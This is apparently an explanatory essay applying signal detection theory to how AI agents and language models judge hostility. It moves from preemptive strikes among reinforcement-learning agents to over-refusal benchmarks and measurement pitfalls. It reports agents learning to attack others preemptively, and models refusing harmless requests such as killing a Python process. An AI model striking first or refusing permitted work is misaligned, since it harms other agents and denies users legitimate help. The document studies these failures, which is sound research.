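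The distinction between a biased belief and a low threshold for action may therefore not apply to such an agent. A large network might still represent how likely an attack is, but its rewards do not require that representation to be accurate or separate from everything else. If the developer later decides that the penalty was too high, there may be no output to divide by w, and the agent will usually need more training.

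#### Training against copies

Developers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. The chance of attack then depends on the policies that training produces, as it did for the two armed sides in the first-strike game.

Agents start out acting almost at random, so if their only options are to strike or hold back, each strikes about half the time. With L at 9, a 50% chance of attack is far above the 10% threshold, so every agent does better by striking, and training makes strikes even more common. Holding back would be the better choice only if the agents started out striking less than 10% of the time, or less than 1% with L at 99.

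Even peaceful agents may not stay peaceful, because training usually makes them choose some actions at random to discover what works. An agent that chooses at random between striking and holding back 10% of the time will strike in at least 5% of encounters. Restraint then cannot last if L is above 19. The random strikes have the same effect as the 5% of committed aggressors in the first-strike game, although no agent gains anything from aggression.

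Developers can also create a biased policy by training it against unusually dangerous opponents. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) reports that agents defending simulated computer networks learned worse policies when they were prepared for a worst-case attacker. Defenders trained against attackers that were also learning did well against simpler attackers, too, even though they had not faced them in training.

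#### Room to retreat

These calculations assume that the agent cannot keep its distance. Suppose instead that it can, and that doing so incurs a loss of 0.2 but prevents an attack as reliably as striking does.

| Penalty for being attacked (L) | Hold back if the chance of attack is | Keep away if it is | Strike if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | below 2.2% | between 2.2% and 80% | above 80% |
| 99 | below 0.2% | between 0.2% and 80% | above 80% |

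A higher penalty for being attacked makes the agent avoid more strangers but not strike any sooner, because avoiding them already keeps it safe. Self-play is also less likely to end in general violence, because untrained agents choosing at random among three options strike only a third of the time, which is too rarely to make striking worthwhile. A severe penalty for being attacked should therefore lead to preemptive strikes mainly where agents cannot escape, or where escaping sacrifices a lot of reward or often fails.

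### Mistakes that the agent never discovers

An agent that strikes first never finds out whether the other was harmless, and neither does one that avoids every suspicious stranger. Jerker Denrell and James March described the general problem in a 2001 paper, *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, and called it the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterward wouldn't sit even on a cold one.

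The effect can mislead even an agent whose rewards are correct. Suppose 0.5% of strangers would attack and L is 99, so the threshold is 1% and the agent should hold back. It estimates the danger from the encounters in which it held back, and strikes if more than 1% of them ended in an attack. One attack in its first 99 encounters pushes the estimate over the threshold, and the chance of at least one is 39%. From then on it strikes every stranger, so it gathers no more evidence and never lowers its estimate.

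Bad luck can make an agent permanently too fearful, but excessive trust caused by good luck corrects itself. If 2% of strangers would attack but the first 50 happen to be peaceful, the agent keeps holding back, so it soon meets an attacker and becomes less trusting.

The psychologist Russell Fazio and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in people playing a computer game called BeanFest. Players decided whether to eat beans of different shapes and markings. Some beans added energy and others took it away. Players learned what a bean did only if they ate it. They came to recognise the harmful beans better than the good ones, partly because they kept avoiding good beans they had wrongly judged to be harmful. The asymmetry largely disappeared when the game revealed what each bean did even if players refused it.

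Random exploration can also correct an artificial agent's excessive fear, by occasionally making it hold back. But in self-play, the same exploration produces the random strikes that make strangers dangerous. Developers can avoid this conflict in a simulation because they control both agents. They could save the simulation's state just before a strike, continue from there without the strike, and tell the agent what the other would have done.

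Classifiers have this problem too if developers learn the truth only about the users the model lets through. If the model blocks harmless users, its records will have no labels showing they were harmless, so retraining it on those records will not correct the mistake.

### What learning agents have done

Researchers have watched agents learn to attack each other in several simulated worlds. Fear is hard to distinguish from other causes, because an agent may also attack to get food, to protect what it has, or because it is rewarded for attacking.

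#### Scarcity and payment for attacks

In 2017 a team led by Joel Leibo at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained pairs of agents to gather apples. Either agent could temporarily remove the other from the game by hitting it with a beam. The agents were more aggressive when apples were scarce, although hitting the other earned nothing in itself. Greed explains this result, which is sometimes described as conflict emerging by itself. An agent that removes its rival can take the remaining apples, so it has a reason to attack even without fear.

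*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) shows two such motives. Its agents gained 5 points for eating food and lost 1 for dying. They lost 0.1 points for attacking alone but gained 1 for attacking as part of a group. With 230 agents, most ate and survived. With 630, those near the food rushed to it, while those farther away formed groups and killed others. The penalty for dying was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference, but crowding can. The reward for group attacks also made killing attractive even to an agent that nobody threatened.

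#### Training among aggressors

DeepMind's Melting Pot is a set of simulated games for testing how agents behave among strangers. In its two Territory games, players earn rewards from the resources they claim. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that a player hit by another's beam is out until the end of the episode and loses all its territory. An early hit therefore takes away nearly everything the player could have earned, which makes L large even though the rules set no explicit penalty.

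In Territory: Rooms, each of nine players starts in its own room, so the players can easily divide the territory peacefully. The researchers trained groups of agents by three methods, A3C, OPRE and V-MPO, and then placed them with "aggressors" they had not met. The table gives the average reward of the agents being tested.

| Agents being tested | Among themselves | Eight of them with one aggressor | One of them with eight aggressors |
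|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 236 | 186 | 27 |
| OPRE | 220 | 158 | 6 |
| V-MPO | 54 | 128 | 6 |
| Agent trained in that setting | — | 204 | 273 |
| Agent acting at random | 10 | 9 | 2 |

Agents that had learned among their own kind did badly when surrounded by aggressors, while an agent trained among aggressors earned more than any group did in peace. The right policy therefore depends on how hostile the neighbours are. But the scores do not show whether the successful agent attacked out of caution or opportunism. Leibo and colleagues say that the best strategy among aggressors is often to wait for them to fight each other and then invade the empty territory.

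The aggressors' training history is closer to the self-play argument. They received no special reward for violence, but they trained alongside agents that did, and they became fairly aggressive themselves. This is consistent with the idea that attacking becomes worthwhile around dangerous agents, but also with the simpler idea that the aggressors learned to take territory from neighbours who were busy fighting. Leibo and colleagues did not run a comparison that would separate these explanations.

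Some agents have good reason to attack almost everyone they meet. In another Melting Pot game, apples grow back only if players leave some uneaten, and some of the apples are in rooms that a single player can guard. Agents in such rooms can learn to shoot whoever comes down the corridor. This low threshold makes sense because the base rate is high: any visitor is likely to take apples. With visitors kept out, the guard can leave some apples uneaten so that they regrow. V-MPO agents scored an average of 99 in this version and 16 in the version without rooms.

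#### Learning to keep away

Other experiments led to avoidance instead of attack. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) had two agents cross the same grid to reach opposite sides or adjacent ones. Each got a reward for arriving, a small penalty for every moment of delay and a large penalty for a collision. Although their positions were symmetrical, one agent learned to go straight and the other to wait or step aside. The agent that went straight was whichever one had happened to find the reward first.

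Neither agent could attack, and a collision hurt both, so an agent could be bold only by refusing to give way. The game resembles chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and a player that expects aggression does better to back down. Fear of harm made the second agent more cautious, not more violent.

Agents that can attack may instead learn to avoid each other. *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023) put agents in a game where another agent's attack did much more damage than leaving the map's safe zone. In two versions of the game, the agents learned not to fight. In most of the others, they spread out to avoid being killed, sometimes leaving the safe zone. The calculation that includes retreat as an option predicts this behavior when being attacked is very harmful.

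But avoidance does not prove that agents have learned to see others as a threat. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), agents' reward functions evolved, so agents inherited what they liked and disliked. When predators were present, most of the prey evolved a fear of them. When the researchers replaced the predators with harmful pitfalls, the agents in all five surviving populations evolved a dislike of one another. Competition for food may explain this dislike, which an observer who saw only that the agents kept apart could easily have mistaken for fear.

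#### The missing experiment

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the penalty itself in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulating populations that reached over 60,000 agents. The agents have no rewards. They gather resources, copy themselves with small random changes, and die, so selection alone shapes their policies. Each policy is a small network without memory that turns what the agent currently senses into an action. In the standard version, an attack kills every agent in a small square ahead of the attacker, and the attacker can then eat what they were carrying.

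The researchers also varied the strength of attacks, but this cannot separate fear from predation as a motive. The preemption argument predicts fewer attacks when attacks are weaker, since a weaker attack does less harm to an agent that holds back. But a weaker attack is also a worse way to get food, so predation alone would also predict fewer attacks.

None of these experiments varied only the penalty for being attacked and then measured how often agents struck first. The claim that a high penalty leads to preemption therefore rests on the derivation, and nobody seems to have demonstrated it in trained agents. By contrast, the effect of weights on a classifier's probabilities has been both derived and measured.

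A suitable experiment would keep food plentiful, give no reward for a kill, and train otherwise identical agents with penalties of 1, 9 and 99. Some opponents would be unable to attack, as in Simunovic and colleagues' experiment with people, so that any strikes against them would reveal motives other than fear. The experiment must also vary whether the agents can escape. If the derivation is right, a higher penalty should produce more strikes where escape is impossible, and mostly more avoidance where it is easy.

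## Measuring whether an AI system is biased or cannot tell

A model that treats too many harmless agents as hostile may have too low a criterion, or it may be poor at telling the two kinds of agent apart. Its developers need to know which, because moving a threshold corrects a criterion, while poor sensitivity calls for better evidence or more training. They can estimate both from the model's hit rate, H, and its false-alarm rate, FA:

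d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. If the criterion lies x standard deviations above the benign peak, z(FA) is −x. The hostile peak lies d′ above the benign one, so z(H) is d′ − x. Subtracting z(FA) from z(H) gives d′. Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives x − d′/2, which is how far the criterion lies above the midpoint between the two peaks.

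The table applies the formulas to three imaginary models, each tested on equal numbers of hostile and benign agents.

| Model | Hostile agents flagged | Benign agents flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| B | 50% | 10% | 70% | 1.28 | +0.64 |
| C | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |

A and B distinguish hostile agents from benign ones equally well, and each would reach 74% accuracy if its developers moved its criterion to the midpoint. C has no bias, so it could improve its score only by getting better at distinguishing the two.

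In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found two real models much like A and B. On a test of when to use a software tool, Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini were almost equally accurate (65% and 64%). But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have (c = +0.76), while Phi-3.5-mini used it for most requests, including many that didn't need it (c = −0.64).

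The best criterion depends on the base rate and the costs, so a bias is not necessarily a fault. If 1% of agents are hostile, A's criterion is best when a miss is about 225 times as harmful as a false alarm, and B's is best when it is about 44 times as harmful. A model that assumes hostile agents are rare will also look reluctant to call agents hostile on a test where half the agents are hostile. A tester should therefore tell the model what base rate and costs to assume, and compare its c with the best value under those assumptions.

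### When the simple formulas mislead

If a model flags every hostile agent in a test, H is 100% and z(H) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a case to the number flagged and one case to the total. With this correction, a model that flags all of 50 hostile agents and 5 of 50 benign ones has a d′ of 3.6. With the same rates on 500 agents of each kind, its d′ would be 4.4. A very high d′ may therefore depend as much on the size of the test as on the model's ability to tell hostile agents from benign ones.

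Language models often give nearly the same answer to everything. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. In 23 of 36 combinations of model and text type, the model gave one answer to more than 95% of the texts. Counting answers wastes most of the information in such cases, so Laubrock used the probabilities that the models assigned to the two answers. These give the AUC, which for hostility would be the chance that a randomly chosen hostile agent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. It requires no threshold, and if the curves are equally wide,

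d′ = √2 × z(AUC).

Models A and B would have an AUC of 82%.

The curves may not be equally wide. Hostile agents could vary more than benign ones, for example if some attack openly and others disguise themselves. If the hostile curve is twice as wide as the benign curve and peaks two benign standard deviations higher, the simple formula gives a different d′ for each criterion, even though the evidence is the same.

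| Benign agents flagged | Hostile agents flagged | d′ from the simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 2% | 49% | 2.0 |

A tester who compared two models with these curves but different criteria would wrongly conclude that the stricter one was more discerning. The following measure avoids the problem, where s is the width of the benign curve divided by the width of the hostile one:

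d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(FA)].

It equals 1.26 in every row. To estimate s, a tester needs hit and false-alarm rates at several criteria, and can get them by treating each level of the model's confidence as a separate criterion. Plotting z(H) against z(FA) then gives a line with slope s.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 in three language models answering factual questions, with correct answers as the signal, so the equal-width formula would have been wrong for all three. The paper prints the formula for d_a with s multiplying z(H) instead of z(FA). That version would not give a constant here, so the paper's AUC figures are safer to rely on.

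### What a test of hostility judgments needs

To count hits and false alarms, the tester must know which agents are really hostile. People's intentions are hard to verify, but a tester who builds a simulation can decide what each agent is trying to do.

Dong and colleagues applied the same idea to physical tools. Their questions describe a situation, such as a very dry room, and ask whether using a certain tool would be wise. Each tool gets a score based on how far the room is from normal and how much the tool changes it. A very dry room is two steps from normal, so a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps scores −3. The correct answer is Yes if the score is above zero. Language models estimated what each tool does, so some of these answers may be wrong, but the conclusions held when the researchers deliberately changed many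 of the estimates.

A test also needs harmless cases that look hostile. Dong and colleagues asked about each pair of tools in two opposite situations. For example, a humidifier is right for a dry room and wrong for a wet one, so a model that reacts only to the word "humidifier" cannot do well. A hostility test could describe an agent deleting a colleague's files in two versions, one where the colleague asked it to free up space and one where it wants to sabotage the colleague's work.

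The evidence should vary in strength so that the tester can see where a model's answers change. In a simulation, the tester could set how often each warning sign appears among hostile and benign agents. The tester would then know the exact likelihood ratio of every scene and could compare the model with an ideal judge.

Some questions should reverse the meaning of Yes. A model that tends to answer No will seem trusting when the question is "Is this agent hostile?" and suspicious when it is "Is this agent harmless?" Dong and colleagues separated this tendency from the model's real threshold by also asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. Suppose a model's criterion for acting is +3 on their evidence scale with the normal wording and −1 with the reversed wording. The average, +1, is its real threshold, and half the difference, 2, is the size of its tendency to answer No.

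### Why ambiguous scenes are not enough

Psychologists usually study this subject under the name hostile attribution bias, the tendency to interpret other people's actions as intentionally hostile. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most widely used measures. The questionnaire has 15 short scenes. The harm is intentional in five, accidental in five and ambiguous in five. In one scene, the respondent walks past some teenagers and hears them laugh. Respondents explain why the other person acted that way and say separately what they would do, which helps to distinguish belief from action.

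Ambiguous scenes have no correct answer, so a test made up only of them gives a single number, the share that a judge calls hostile. Both bias and poor sensitivity can raise this share. Suppose the scenes lean slightly towards innocence, with evidence halfway between the benign peak and the midpoint. A judge with a sensitivity of 3 and no bias would call 23% of them hostile. The two judges in the table both call 45% of them hostile, one because of bias and the other because of poor sensitivity.

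| Judge | d′ | c | Ambiguous scenes called hostile | Hostile scenes called hostile | Harmless scenes called hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning but suspicious | 3 | −0.63 | 45% | 98% | 19% |
| Undiscerning but unbiased | 0.5 | 0 | 45% | 60% | 40% |

The clear scenes show whether a respondent is biased or cannot tell who is hostile. The questionnaire includes some, but with five of each kind, a respondent's hit and false-alarm rates could change only in steps of 20 percentage points. A test of a language model can include thousands of clear scenes, which makes those steps much smaller.

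Lyu and colleagues used language models only to score people's written answers. Their results don't show whether the models themselves are prone to see hostility.

### Reluctance to act

Dong and colleagues gave their tool questions to 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They could determine the criterion well for 21 of the models they ran without step-by-step reasoning, and 18 of these were reluctant to act, meaning they answered Yes less often than the evidence warranted. When the researchers retested 16 models with reversed wordings, four were reluctant mostly because of a bias toward answering No. The other 12 were still reluctant after the researchers accounted for this bias.

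The size of the reluctance is uncertain. The models' answers depended on whether a tool would help but hardly at all on how much it would help. The typical model answered Yes to 43% of questions with a score of +1 and 46% of those with a score of +3. In nine of the 21 models, the share of Yes answers never reached 50%, so the criterion for those models is a point on a fitted curve, not a level observed in their answers.

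These results are weak evidence of how readily a model would treat another agent as hostile. A model that is reluctant to act might be slow both to fire on a stranger and to let one in. A model's criterion also does not seem to carry over from one kind of decision to another. Sensitivity on the tool questions predicted sensitivity on three of four other tests of when to act. The criterion on the tool questions had no significant correlation with the criterion on three of the four tests, and on the fourth the correlation depended on three models. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, had criteria of opposite sign.

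### Moving the criterion

Dong and colleagues also changed some models' criteria by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activations while it runs. They derived the pattern from the model's own Yes and No answers to the tool questions, then applied it during the separate test of when to use a software tool. All five models in the main experiment became more likely to use the tool. Mistral-Small-24B's use of it rose from 37% to 55% of requests, its c fell from +0.39 to −0.13, and its accuracy fell by three percentage points.

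Sensitivity (d′) changed little, partly because the researchers chose only from steering strengths that kept it within 25% of its original value. Of the 16 models, 11 became significantly more ready to act, but only four of those passed both checks of whether the effect was specific to the chosen pattern.

They then trained four models to imitate their own steered copies. On every other benchmark they scored, the models' criteria moved towards acting, with almost no change in AUC where they could measure it. But on the original tool questions, most of the shift changed direction when they reversed the meaning of Yes. Qwen3-8B chose to act 30 percentage points more often with the normal wording but 11 points less often with the reversed wordings, so it had mostly learned to say Yes. A developer who tried to adjust a model's threshold for hostility this way could also teach it to say Yes without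 noticing.

Cacioli tested a simpler way to move the criterion: changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave 168,000 answers to factual questions at seven temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2 moved the criterion as predicted, but it also increased the AUC, which measures how well the probability of each answer separated correct answers from wrong ones, by 0.07 to 0.15.

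The models had not become more knowledgeable. The base version of Llama-3-8B, for example, answered 59% of one set of questions correctly at the lowest temperature and 34% at the highest. Temperature changed both the models' answers and the spread of the probabilities. A tester who compared two models at different temperatures could therefore mistake the effect of temperature for a difference in sensitivity. Cacioli's questions concern facts, so the study is useful here only as a warning about method, not as evidence about hostility.

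In Laubrock's experiments, changing the order of the possible answers from "human or AI" to "AI or human" moved the criterion, c, by an average of 0.78, more than the distance between model A's criterion and the midpoint. Testers can reduce this effect by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results.

### Information that does not reach the answer

A model whose answers are no better than chance may still contain the information needed to answer well. Laubrock studied six base models, which had learned only to continue text, and versions of those models after post-training, the further training that turns them into assistants. For each, he trained probes, which are simple classifiers meant to predict the correct answer from the model's internal activations.

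| Texts | Typical d′ of the probes | d′ of the post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat messages | 1.35 | −0.81 to +0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −1.01 to +0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.49 to +0.68 |

A negative d′ means a model labeled human texts as AI more often than it did AI texts. Bias cannot cause this, because it shifts the answers to all the texts in the same direction. The models were using real differences between the texts but interpreting them backwards.

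Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by an average of 0.34. But several base models were poor at judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, and post-training corrected this.

Simple word counts separated the texts at least as well as the probes did, so the probes may have picked up only differences in vocabulary and do not prove that the models had identified who wrote each text. A probe trained on newspaper segments also ranked the chat messages backwards. Laubrock found the same problem with training, where about 2,000 correctly labelled news examples improved one model's answers about newspapers and textbooks but reversed its answers about chats.

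Authorship is a different question from hostility, but the same failure would matter for a model that judges other agents. If a probe distinguished attackers from harmless agents well but the model's answers did not, its developers might be able to improve the answers without giving the model better evidence. They would have to check the probe on new kinds of encounters, because a sign of hostility in one setting might be a sign of harmlessness in another.

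### Using a stated base rate

Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts an AI had written. When the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, the prior odds that a text is by an AI rise from 1:4 to 4:1. An ideal judge would therefore multiply its odds for every text by 16, which adds ln(16) = 2.77 to the log odds.

The base models gave the base rate too little weight, adding only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six models gave it too much, adding between 3.67 and 10.93. The excess depended on the wording. Post-trained Gemma 3 4B added 10.65 when the sentence named the AI share first and 5.61 when it named the human share first. Post-trained models also gave more extreme odds in general, so some of them may exaggerate all evidence, including base rates.

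Errors of this kind would be serious in screening for hostile agents. Suppose a model's initial estimate is that half of all agents are hostile, and a developer tells it that only 1% are. If the model changed its log odds by twice the correct amount, it would act as if about 1 agent in 9,800 were hostile and would miss many attackers. If it changed them by half the correct amount, it would act as if 9% were hostile and raise too many false alarms. A test with a single base rate could not detect either error. Laubrock's results make such errors plausible, but he did not test judgments of hostility.

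### How models judge a whistleblower's motives

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) comes closest to measuring hostile attribution in language models. In its main scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Models and people rated from 1 to 6 how much various motives explained the doctor's choice.

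Google's Gemma 4 12B rated the doctor's malice, meaning a wish to harm or humiliate others, 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did, depending on what the doctor had done. When the doctor reported the fraud, four Claude models and five older models from several companies also rated malice lower than people did, and they rated self-interest lower too.

The difference was larger when nobody suggested any motives. In a similar story about an insurance company, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people said that the whistleblower wanted to harm or embarrass colleagues, while at most 1% of Gemma's answers named such a motive. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the whistleblower a grudge, the share of Gemma's answers that did so rose to between 55% and 93%. When they added a sentence about moving an armchair instead, the share was 7% or less. Gemma can therefore detect a reason for malice, but it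 rarely suggests malice without one.

Post-training might have taught the model to hide its suspicions. To check, Wu and Shi trained probes for each motive on short texts that state why somebody acted. They then compared the probes' readings with the model's ratings on a common scale, where 0 matches texts that state an opposite motive and 1 matches texts that state the motive itself.

| Motive, when the doctor reports to the clinic | Internal reading | Model's rating |
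|---|---|---|
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

For the two selfish or malicious motives, the differences between the model's ratings and the internal readings were small enough to be due to chance, so there was no sign of hidden suspicion. The ratings for duty and concern were much higher than the readings, which suggests that the model exaggerates virtue when it answers. The probes read only one pattern of activity for each motive, so they could miss suspicion that the model represents in another way.

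These results count against the idea that language models generally see hostility in others. They cannot show that the models are too trusting, because Wu and Shi compared the models' judgments with people's opinions rather than with a known motive, and people may be too suspicious of whistleblowers. Both stories also concern someone who could expose wrongdoing, and the model judges that person from the position of an onlooker with nothing to lose. It might reach a different judgment about a stranger who could harm it.

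## Language models that refuse harmless requests

Wu and Shi found that a language model rarely attributes malice to a person in a story. Yet models sometimes refuse harmless requests as though the user were dangerous. For example, when asked how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a running program, Meta's Llama 2 replied that it could not give advice on harming living beings. Such over-refusal is a false alarm, and the corresponding miss is helping a user who intends harm.

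One explanation is that training has given models a low threshold for inferring malicious intent. A harmful answer can injure people and embarrass the developer, whereas a needless refusal usually annoys one user, who may never report it. Developers who notice harmful answers more readily will probably penalise them more heavily in training. Suppose 8% of requests are malicious, as *PreAct-Bench* assumed, and a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal. The model should then refuse whenever the likelihood ratio of malicious to harmless intent exceeds 0.115, which means refusing unless a request is almost nine times as typical of harmless users as of malicious ones. Since few users are malicious, many of these refusals would be false alarms.

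The same refusals could have other causes:

- The model may be poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It would then also help with many harmful ones.
- The model may react to alarming words such as "kill" without estimating anyone's intentions.
- The model may treat some information as too dangerous to give to anybody. A locksmith who won't teach strangers to pick locks need not suspect any particular stranger.

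### The first benchmarks

*XSTest* (2023) tests models on 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, and on unsafe requests for contrast. Several leading models of the time refused many of the safe requests. *XSTest* attributes these refusals to "lexical overfitting", an overreaction to particular words and phrases. This favours the second explanation in the list.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*. They had one language model write harmful requests and rewrite each as several harmless ones that other models might still refuse. A panel of three models then removed any that still seemed harmful, which left 80,000. They compared 32 models on about 1,000 of the hardest harmless requests and 600 harmful ones. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings).

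Models with equal sensitivity and different criteria would have a correlation of 1, so most of the 32 seem to have differed mainly in how readily they refused. The correlation doesn't show what they were reacting to, because a model that refused every request containing a word from a list would also refuse more harmful and harmless requests if the list were longer.

Cui and colleagues also instructed some models to be safe as well as helpful. With this instruction, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo went from refusing 62% of harmful requests to refusing about 97%, and from refusing 13% of hard harmless requests to refusing about 68%. Its sensitivity (d′) stayed at about 1.4, while its criterion (c) fell from about +0.4 to −1.2. The published increases in refusal rates are approximate, so sensitivity may have changed modestly, but the criterion clearly changed much more.

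These rates are far higher than users would see in ordinary conversation, because the hard set contains only requests that at least three leading models had already refused. Cui and colleagues note that models refuse very few randomly chosen requests. Some of the labels are also debatable. One request labelled harmless asks for legitimate ways to keep one's assets from being discovered, which could come from a worried saver or somebody hiding money from a court.

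### Refusing more without being safer

A larger audit found almost no relationship between the two kinds of error. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models whose developers had published their parameters. The correlation between refusing harmless requests and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones was −0.03. Four of the models show why, with these results on OR-Bench:

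| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Llama and DeepSeek differ as they would if one had a low threshold for refusing requests and the other a high one. But Qwen rarely refuses harmless requests or answers unsafe ones, while Airavata often does both, so much of Airavata's over-refusal must come from being bad at telling the two kinds of request apart. Raising its threshold for refusing, with no other change, would lead it to give even more unsafe answers.

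The audit does not contradict the correlation of 0.89, because the two studies measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted how often models refused harmful requests, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers. A model that corrects the premise of a hateful prompt has not refused it, but its answer is safe. The audit's measure of unsafe answers is also unreliable. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every response. Across models and benchmarks, the two judges' estimates of over-refusal correlated at 0.99, but their estimates of unsafe answers correlated at only 0.36. Random errors in a measure pull its correlation with any other measure towards zero.

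Some of the refusals in the audit are hard to explain as suspicion of the user. Llama-3-8B declined to respond to a prompt expressing its writer's pride in being Jewish, on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory. Pride in one's heritage is no evidence of malice, so the model was probably reacting to the subject. In one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of benign prompts about Jewish people and 9% of benign prompts overall.

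### When users explain their reasons

If over-refusal came from suspicion, a good explanation from the user should reduce it. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote requests for help breaking rules that do not deserve obedience, such as rules that are unjust, unfairly applied, or made by an authority with no right to impose them. In one case, a journalist wants to get around an authoritarian government's censorship. The researchers tested 18 configurations of models from seven families on 1,290 cases, including some where the rule was fair and the model should refuse.

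The models failed to give usable help in 75% of the cases where breaking the rule was justified and in 96% of the cases where it was not. They failed to help even in 60% of the justified cases that required no knowledge that is dangerous in itself. If withholding help with breaking a fair rule counts as a hit, the pooled results give a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about −1.2, a strong bias toward refusing.

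xAI's Grok-4 helped most often, in 58% of the justified cases, but it also helped in a third of the unjustified ones. Its d′ was about 0.6 and its c about −0.1, so it was less ready to refuse but worse than the pooled models at telling the two kinds of case apart.

In cases where breaking a rule was justified, models discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience in more than half of their refusals. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models can often reason about whether a rule is legitimate but don't act on that reasoning. This fits a policy against helping people break rules, whatever their motives, better than it fits an inference that the user is malicious. The evidence isn't decisive, because a model can discuss a reason without accepting it, and two human reviewers found that the automated judge credited models with such discussion too often. A model also can't check a user's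 story, so it could believe most users and still refuse if it gave enough weight to the harm a liar might do.

### The form of refusals in training

Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Refuse without Refusal* that the wording of training examples affects over-refusal. They trained four small models on 1,024 ordinary requests with answers and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. Some models learned from responses that began with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that" and then gave reasons, while others learned from the reasons alone. In another version, the reasons named the specific act the user had asked about.

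The table shows results for two of the models, with harmless requests taken from XSTest. The rates used to calculate d′ and c are rounded to whole percentages, so the last two columns are approximate.

| Model | Safe responses in training | Harmful requests not fulfilled | Harmless requests not fulfilled | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stock phrase and reasons | 98% | 61% | 1.8 | −1.2 |
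| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasons only | 98% | 29% | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasons that name the act | 96% | 20% | 2.6 | −0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Stock phrase and reasons | 99% | 51% | 2.3 | −1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Reasons only | 96% | 25% | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Reasons that name the act | 94% | 17% | 2.5 | −0.3 |

Kim and Kim argue that stock phrases make it harder for a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The Llama results support this, since removing the stock phrase raised d′ considerably. For Mistral, d′ hardly changed, and most of the improvement came from the model becoming less ready to refuse.

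Even a stock phrase that isn't a refusal can make a model fulfill fewer harmless requests. When the researchers began every reasons-only response with "Thank you for asking!", Llama fulfilled 44% of the harmless requests instead of 71%. They suggest that a repeated opening leads the model to associate a fixed kind of response with superficial features of the request.

They tested this by attaching the stock refusal only to training requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama went from fulfilling 88% of harmless "shoot" requests to 72%, while its responses to most of the other words hardly changed. The effect was smaller for "kill", where the share fell from 82% to 76%, or three requests out of 50. The effect for "money" is unclear, because the share of "money" requests fulfilled fell from 60% to 42% even when the researchers had chosen a different word. The experiment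 shows that training can produce a reaction to alarming words, but not how much of the over-refusal in commercial models arises this way.

Older commercial models refused in stock phrases. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of 144 unexplained refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o were identical. It reports that newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. Kim and Kim's results suggest that training on such responses might reduce false refusals, but they did not test any model with more than 80 billion parameters.

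### What system prompts change

A developer can also influence a finished model through its system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured whether such instructions change a model's criterion or its sensitivity. They wrote eight types of prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests, or asking for clarification. Each type had vague, explicit and very explicit versions, the last of which also included instructions for when the model was unsure. Each version had three wordings, which made 72 prompts.

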